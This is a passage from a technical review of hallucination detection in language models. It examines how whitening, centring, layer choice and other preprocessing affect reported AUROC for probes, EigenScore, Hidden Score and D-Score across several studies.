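Whitening made a weak signal visible in GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, used 30 prompts to induce each of three types of failure:

- Type 1, drift, from openings with little context, such as "For example".
- Type 2, commitment to a wrong meaning, from ambiguous openings such as "The bank announced record levels of".
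- Type 3, gaps in knowledge, from invented terms and contradictions.

Korun fitted the whitening on about 2,400 hidden states from 40 other prompts. It kept 256 of 768 components, which explained 99.7% of the variance, and grouped the whitened vectors into 40 clusters. The main measure was a new token's highest cosine similarity to any cluster centre. Before whitening, this similarity was about 0.993 for nearly all tokens. After whitening, it averaged 0.180 for type 2, 0.172 for type 1 and 0.168 for type 3, the order Korun's theory predicts.

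Korun repeated the generation with 20 random seeds. The table gives the results after whitening, corrected for multiple comparisons. The last column gives the AUROC, calculated from the median effect size r as (1 + |r|)/2.

| Comparison | Significant runs | Runs with the same direction | Median effect size | Equivalent AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 2 and type 3 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | −0.31 | 66% |
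| Type 1 and type 2 | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Type 1 and type 3 | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | −0.15 | 58% |

Only types 2 and 3 separated with any reliability, and that effect is modest. Korun also looked for a difference between types 1 and 2 in six separate bands of components and found none, which he attributes to the model's small size. He expects larger models to show a clearer difference but didn't test one.

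Whitening also removed a signal from the length of the hidden states. Before whitening, length separated type 3 from each of the other types in 4 of 20 runs. After whitening, length is the Mahalanobis distance within the 256 components, and it was significant in only 5% to 10% of runs, even without the correction.

An earlier result shows that such small effects can mislead. The entropy of a token's similarities to the clusters (a different quantity from matrix entropy) separated types 1 and 3 in 65% of runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only 5% with 30. The random seeds changed the generated text but not the prompts, so the result's dependence on the particular prompts could not be detected from 20 consistent runs.

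None of the comparisons is between true and false answers. Korun assigned the types by prompt, not by checking each output, so the remaining difference between types 2 and 3 could also reflect subject matter or wording.

### Whitening before a trained classifier

Whitening usually lowers accuracy when a trained classifier follows it. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested five forms of whitening on sentence vectors from eight models and seven datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT, which has 768 dimensions, and from 81.4% to 66.4% for Llama 2, which has 4,096.

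The results for Llama 2 suggest that estimation error is a large part of the reason.

| Dataset | Examples | Accuracy before whitening | Accuracy after whitening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRPC | 1,513 | 72.3% | 66.8% |
| CR | 3,777 | 89.2% | 61.3% |
| TREC | 5,956 | 89.3% | 61.0% |
| SST-F | 8,544 | 47.4% | 35.1% |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | 96.2% | 86.3% |
| MPQA | 10,608 | 88.3% | 78.3% |
| MR | 10,664 | 87.1% | 76.0% |

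Accuracy fell by about 28 points on CR and TREC, but by 10 to 12 points on the four larger datasets. MRPC is an exception, perhaps because the classifier had learned little there to begin with. Accuracy fell even though whitening made the Llama 2 vectors almost perfectly isotropic, so an even spectrum is not a sufficient goal.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found a similar loss in hallucination detection. They trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply both correct and hallucinated text. The table shows AUROC averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs.

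| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.2% |
| The same, after ZCA whitening | 79.0% |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 92.0% |
| Position along the difference between the two class means | 83.4% |
| Unpenalized logistic regression, with that direction removed | 49.9% |

The difference between the class means is evidently essential, although its direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. The average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space accounts for only 0.024%, so a direction with 2% would have about 80 times the average variance. Whitening would therefore shrink such a direction relative to most others.

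Another of their results supports this explanation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a classifier reached 79.5% with only the five leading components, 92.5% with 100, and 94.0% with all of them. Most of the usable signal is therefore in the first hundred components, but much of it is beyond the first five. Whitening all the components gives the thousands after the first hundred the same weight as the ones that carry most of the signal, while deleting the first 41, as the rule of thumb suggests, could remove part of the signal.

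Whitening affects a linear classifier only through the penalty on large weights, as standardization does in the probe by Rathmayr and colleagues. Before whitening, the penalty limits how much the classifier uses low-variance directions. Whitening removes this limit, so the classifier can fit noise more easily. With five-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues had about 3,300 training examples, fewer than the number of dimensions in any of the three models.

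Discriminant analysis also uses whitening but did much better. It scores a hidden state x by (Wx) · (Wδ), where δ is the difference between the class means and W whitens the variation within the classes. It computes its direction from the two means and the covariance instead of learning thousands of separate weights, and shrinkage limits how much whitening amplifies noisy directions. The loss from ZCA whitening therefore means only that a classifier can easily misuse a poor covariance estimate, not that covariance information is useless.

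Korun's result is compatible with this. He kept only 256 components, with about nine reference vectors for each, and measured cosine similarity, which has no trainable weights to reduce the influence of a dominant direction. Lee and colleagues used a classifier that could reduce that influence without whitening, so whitening had little left to improve.

### Why the probe results don't settle the question for spectral scores

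A difference between class means barely affects EigenScore. If hallucination moved all ten answers to a question by the same vector, it would change their shared component alone, which affects only one of the ten factors in the determinant. Whitening could therefore ruin a probe that relies on this shift without affecting the disagreement that EigenScore measures, or the reverse.

Lee and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of the two classes on TruthfulQA. The 20 largest eigenvalues of the two matrices had a correlation of at least 0.96, and they conclude that the signal is in the means, not the covariance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two steeply falling spectra would correlate highly. Their matrices also describe variation across questions, whereas EigenScore's matrix describes variation among answers to the same question.

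The probe's signal may not carry over to text the model writes itself. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 TruthfulQA examples, detection reached 94.3% on the supplied pairs. The mean difference from those pairs gave an AUROC of 47.7% on the model's own answers, about the same as guessing. It was also almost perpendicular to the mean difference computed from the model's own answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

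Sentence-similarity tests are a closer comparison for spectral scores, because both use inner products between vectors and neither has trained weights to compensate for whitening. Results on these tests are more favourable to whitening but still mixed. Forooghi and colleagues confirmed that whitening helps BERT and found that it also helps Llama, even though it made both worse at classification. Whitening lowered the results for OpenAI's embeddings and for several models already trained to compare sentences.

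## How far reported detection performance depends on preprocessing

Whitening helped in some cosine-similarity tests and harmed trained probes, but we can't predict its effect on EigenScore or the Hidden Score from either result. To test this directly, researchers would need to sample one set of answers, save their hidden states, and compute the same score several times, changing only the preprocessing. No such experiment seems to have been published for centring, rescaling, whitening or leaving out the first token. Researchers have instead published several versions of nominally the same score, tested on different models and questions.

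### Five versions of EigenScore

The table compares the original EigenScore, by Chen and colleagues, with four later versions. Li and colleagues include one in their benchmark, OpenHalDet, and the other three are baselines for other detectors. "Not stated" means that the paper's main description omits the setting.

| Setting | Chen and colleagues (INSIDE) | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues (OpenHalDet) | Quantized-model study | Lee and colleagues |
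| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer | Middle | Middle | Last available | Final | Not stated |
| Token | Last | Last | Average over saved answer tokens | Last | Last |
| Centring | Over each vector's features | Not stated | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Each dimension, using training data |
| Clipping | Yes, in the main results | Not stated | None described | None described | Not stated |
| Scaling | Division by d − 1, judging by the printed eigenvalues | Not stated | Ambiguous | Division by d | Each dimension divided by its standard deviation |
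| Floor α | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Not stated |
| Number format | Not stated | Not stated | 64-bit for the matrix | 4-bit weights, bfloat16 computation | Not stated |
| Answers per question | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | Not stated |
| Sampling temperature | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Not stated |
| AUROC | 76.5–83.8% | 70.6–85.1% | 60.9–65.1% (model averages) | 43.3–52.9% | 54.2–59.4% (dataset averages) |

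Some of the ambiguities could change the score a lot. OpenHalDet computes the score from a "covariance matrix across stochastic samples", which could be either a 5 × 5 matrix, with one row per answer, or a d × d matrix. Computing the 5 × 5 matrix normally means subtracting each vector's own mean and dividing by d − 1, while computing the d × d matrix means subtracting the average answer and dividing by 4. With d = 4,096, the d × d version makes the eigenvalues about 1,000 times larger relative to α, which can reverse the order of two questions, as in the earlier example with five answers and seven phrasings.

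It is also uncertain which layer the EigenScore results came from. Li and colleagues' code takes the last layer the pipeline saved, and one configuration they describe saves only a window of middle layers and the last few tokens of each answer. "Last available" most naturally means the model's final layer, but if the results came from that configuration, it would mean a layer not far past the middle of the network.

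### How much of the drop in AUROC comes from the hidden states?

EigenScore and lexical similarity both did much worse in OpenHalDet than in INSIDE. Lexical similarity uses only the wording of the answers, so its drop gives a rough estimate of how much harder the newer test was. The table averages each method's results over the three models in INSIDE and the four main models in OpenHalDet.

| Dataset | EigenScore, INSIDE | EigenScore, OpenHalDet | Lexical similarity, INSIDE | Lexical similarity, OpenHalDet |
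| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoQA | 78.8% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 63.2% |
| SQuAD | 82.3% | 65.1% | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| TriviaQA | 82.0% | 75.3% | 81.2% | 76.8% |

EigenScore fell by about 17 points on CoQA and SQuAD and by 7 on TriviaQA. Lexical similarity fell by roughly half to two-thirds as much on each dataset. The difference, about 6 points on CoQA, 9 on SQuAD and 2 on TriviaQA, reflects everything that affects EigenScore alone, including layer, pooling, centring and scaling. INSIDE's clipping probably accounts for about one point of that difference.

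Even the remaining points may have little to do with hidden states, because the rule for labelling answers as correct affects the two methods differently. INSIDE tested six such rules using LLaMA-7B on CoQA. Depending on the rule, EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 75.9% to 83.5%, and its lead over lexical similarity ranged from 0.6 to 5.6 points. OpenHalDet uses a different labelling method, in which a language model compares each response with the reference answers. INSIDE also leaves out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, which OpenHalDet's version of the dataset includes.

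Results from Wang and colleagues' version of EigenScore call for the same caution. It matches the original in layer, token, α and number of answers, and both papers report results with the same correctness rule. Yet EigenScore averaged 71.9% on SQuAD across Wang and colleagues' three models, compared with 82.0% in INSIDE. Sampling temperature explains some of the gap. When Wang and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to INSIDE's value of 0.5 for Mistral-7B, the SQuAD result rose from 71.2% to 73.3%. The two studies also used different models and may have differed in clipping and centring. If studies with such similar settings can be 10 points apart, a gap of 6 or 9 points is weak evidence about preprocessing.

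The number of answers also affects detection performance. Wang and colleagues found that increasing it from 10 to 20 raised EigenScore's average on Llama-2-7B-chat from 76.2% to 78.1%. OpenHalDet uses only five answers.

### Score direction and small test sets

OpenHalDet's overall averages probably make weak detectors look better than they are. None of the more than 1,000 AUROC values in its per-dataset results is below 50%, although many are close to it. Li and colleagues mention a common "score-orientation rule" for detectors whose direction may vary, so they probably reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC fell below 50%. An EigenScore result of 53% could therefore be 47% under the original assumption that high scores indicate hallucination.

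Reversing scores has the largest effect on small test sets. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and Li and colleagues keep a fifth of each dataset for testing. The printed values for Qwen3-8B are consistent with a test set of 33 answers, 11 in one class and 22 in the other. On such a set, a random score's AUROC would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Reporting whichever direction gives more than 50% would raise its expected AUROC from 50% to about 59%.

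The sample from HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, may have been even smaller for this model. Of the 17 printed values, 15 are multiples of 1/64 and the other two lie halfway between such multiples, as ties would produce. The values may therefore be based on only 64 pairs of a correct and a hallucinated answer, for example from eight answers of each kind. EigenScore's result of 54.7% on this dataset is almost no evidence of how well it detects hallucinations.

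EigenScore's results also vary widely between models. On the code datasets, it averaged 72.1% with Llama-3.1-8B, the highest of all the detectors, but only 53.7% with Qwen3-14B. The preprocessing was presumably the same for both, so this variation must come from the models, their answers, or chance.

### Final layers and averaged tokens

Chen and colleagues found that EigenScore does worse in the first and last layers than near the middle, so OpenHalDet, which appears to use the final layer, is a poor test of the original method. They also recommend using the last token rather than averaging all tokens. But their plot compares the last token in the middle layer with averaged tokens in the last layer, so it doesn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the layer.

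The choice of layer hardly matters for effective rank. Wang and colleagues computed it on Llama-2-7B-chat from the last token in either the middle or the last layer.

| Answers per question | Average AUROC, middle layer | Average AUROC, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| 15 | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| 20 | 78.3% | 78.1% |

The difference was at most 0.7 points on any dataset. The last layer therefore still contains most of the information that effective rank uses, at least in this model.

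The floor α might explain why EigenScore is more sensitive than effective rank to the choice of layer. Ordinary tokens' vectors grow longer towards the end of the network, but α stays at 0.001. Small differences in wording near the floor in the middle layer can then rise well above it in the last layer, and EigenScore counts them as additional disagreement. Effective rank has no floor and ignores overall vector length. Scaling α with the average squared length of the vectors in each layer could test this explanation.

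Averaging over tokens also makes the score depend on answer length. Suppose each token's vector has an independent part with squared length v. The average over T tokens then has an independent part with squared length v/T, so making the answers ten times as long reduces the squared differences between them tenfold. In a matrix of five answers with a large shared component, this lowers four of the five eigenvalues tenfold. If those eigenvalues are still well above the floor, EigenScore falls by 0.8 in base-10 units, and the longer answers look more consistent. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, but it could still change the ranking of questions whose answers differ in length.

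### Tests that supply the answers

The lowest EigenScore results come from a test in which the method could not work. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* uses three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 4-bit weights. For each prompt, the dataset supplies one true and one false answer. A probe reads the supplied answer, but EigenScore uses ten new answers that the model generates from the prompt alone, so the score does not depend on which supplied answer is being judged.

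The true and false answers to a prompt therefore get the same EigenScore, apart from sampling noise. Without that noise, both classes would have the same set of scores, and AUROC would be exactly 50% however well EigenScore measures the model's uncertainty. The 12 reported values average 50.0% and range from 43.3% to 52.9%. Aizierjiang Aiersilan, who ran the study, also attributes the result to this mismatch. The results therefore can't show whether using the final layer, 4-bit weights or any other preprocessing choice affects detection.

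Lee and colleagues also use supplied answers. Their INSIDE baseline reached 55.9% on TruthfulQA, 59.4% on HaluEval-Dialogue and 54.2% on FaithDial, averaging 56.5%. The HaluEval-Dialogue result is an average over three models on 20,000 examples, so it is too far above 50% to be chance. The score must have depended on the supplied answers, but Lee and colleagues don't explain how they computed it. They extracted only the last token's hidden state from each example, whereas EigenScore requires several answers to the same question.

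Lee and colleagues' baseline for LLM-Check, the method that includes the Hidden Score, was 50.0% on all three datasets. A useless score would normally vary a little around 50%, and with datasets of this size, all three averages would round to 50.0% by chance only about once in a thousand times. More likely, the score was the same for every example, perhaps because the method needs a vector for each token and had only one. Lee and colleagues standardized each dimension for all the methods they compared, but they didn't run either baseline without standardization. They note that some of the methods were used outside the setting they were designed for.

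### D-Score and Hidden Score

Raimondi and colleagues compared the D-Score with the Hidden Score, computing both from uncentred token matrices. They tested the scores on FAVA, a set of model-written texts with marked factual errors, and on the summarization part of RAGTruth, where a response should agree with a supplied document.

| Dataset and model | Hidden Score | D-Score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
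| FAVA, Llama-2-7B | 58.44% | 62.87% | 4.43 |
| FAVA, Llama-3-8B | 57.10% | 66.98% | 9.88 |
| FAVA, Vicuna-7B | 58.22% | 63.93% | 5.71 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 54.11% | 57.30% | 3.19 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 54.95% | 61.53% | 6.58 |
| RAGTruth, Vicuna-7B | 51.93% | 60.20% | 8.27 |

The D-Score leads by 6.3 points on average. This may be because counting directions works better than averaging their logarithms, as Raimondi and colleagues argue, but the comparison does not rule out several other explanations.

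Choosing settings on the evaluation data can inflate the reported AUROC. Raimondi and colleagues report the best layer for each model, and the D-Score also requires choosing a tolerance τ. The rates reported for FAVA are consistent with 167 hallucinated and 167 correct responses, which gives a standard error of about 3 points for each AUROC. With five equally good, independent settings, reporting the best one on the same data would add about 3.5 points to the AUROC by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the number of independent settings is much smaller than the number tried. Raimondi and colleagues also found similar AUROC across a broad range of layers and tolerances on Llama-3-8B, which makes a single lucky setting less likely. They recommend choosing these settings on separate data but did not do so for their main results.

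Response length could also confound the results, since longer responses can have a higher D-Score and more opportunities for an error. Raimondi and colleagues suggest testing texts of similar length separately, but they don't report such a test or the AUROC of length alone. They also don't test centring, normalization or leaving out the first token. If the best layer performs best only because the first token dominates less there, removing that token could change both which layer is best and the gap between the scores.

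The data behind the comparison also have problems. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, the Hidden Score's printed rates fit a sample of 442 responses, while the D-Score's fit 482, so the two AUROCs probably come from different samples. On FAVA, each of three simpler baselines has the same reported AUROC, to two decimal places, for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Two different models would almost never produce such matches, so one set of values is probably a copying error. Neither problem affects the Hidden Score's results on the other two models, where the D-Score's lead is larger.

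The ranking of methods also depends on the performance measure. At a false-alarm rate of about 5% on RAGTruth with Llama-3-8B, the Hidden Score found 15.8% of hallucinations and the D-Score found 12.9%. A user who can tolerate few false alarms might therefore prefer the Hidden Score, even though its AUROC is lower.

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the D-Score works best when the model recognizes the error. To test this, they asked each model whether a response contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated responses that it failed to flag. On Llama-3-8B, the D-Score rose from 66.98% to 72.51%. But the Hidden Score rose by almost as much, from 57.10% to 62.17%, so recognizing errors doesn't explain the D-Score's lead. The remaining subset should still contain all 167 correct responses, but its reported size is only 118.

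Both scores are modest detectors on these datasets. Wang and colleagues also tested a score that uses a single response, computing effective rank over every three neighbouring layers and averaging the results. It was also a modest detector, with an AUROC of about 57%, and its value was close to 1.9 for nearly every response.

### Effect sizes by type of comparison

The comparisons fall into three groups, according to whether the authors changed preprocessing alone, changed it along with other things, or didn't report it.

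| Group | Comparison | Effect on AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprocessing alone | EigenScore with and without clipping (Chen and colleagues) | +0.6 to +1.2 points |
| Preprocessing alone | Trained probe with and without whitening (Lee and colleagues) | −16.2 points |
| Preprocessing and other changes | Effective rank instead of EigenScore (Wang and colleagues) | +0.2 to +0.6 points on average |
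| Preprocessing and other changes | EigenScore in OpenHalDet (Li and colleagues) instead of INSIDE | −7 to −17 points, or −2 to −9 relative to lexical similarity |
| Preprocessing not reported | INSIDE and LLM-Check baselines (Lee and colleagues) | Unknown; AUROC was 56.5% and 50.0% |

The clipping and whitening results don't show how preprocessing affects a covariance spectrum, because clipping changed the generated answers and the whitening result concerns a trained classifier. The correction by Yeats and colleagues had a much larger effect on the Hidden Score, but it adjusts the finished score rather than the matrix.

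The comparison by Wang and colleagues is the best controlled in the second group because it keeps the models, datasets, layer and token fixed. If their EigenScore follows the original formula, the comparison changes the centring, the floor and the formula together. The small net effect suggests that none of these changes matters much for last-token vectors, unless their effects cancel.

Studies of other recent detectors also leave the effect of preprocessing unclear. Wang and colleagues varied the layers, temperature and number of answers in their main experiments, but not the centring or scaling. The ablation by Srey and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't isolate the effect of scaling to unit length. There doesn't appear to be a published comparison of EigenTrack with and without centred or rescaled hidden states.

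A controlled test would need little extra computing once the hidden states are saved. In Li and colleagues' timing measurements on Llama-3.2-3B, EigenScore took 434 seconds for up to 100 questions, and most of that time went to generating the extra answers. Computing the score from saved hidden states took 7.5 milliseconds per question, so testing ten versions with different centring, scaling and floors would take less than a tenth of a second per question. The saved data wouldn't be enough to test first-token exclusion in the Hidden Score, because OpenHalDet saves hidden states only for generated tokens and the first token belongs to the prompt.
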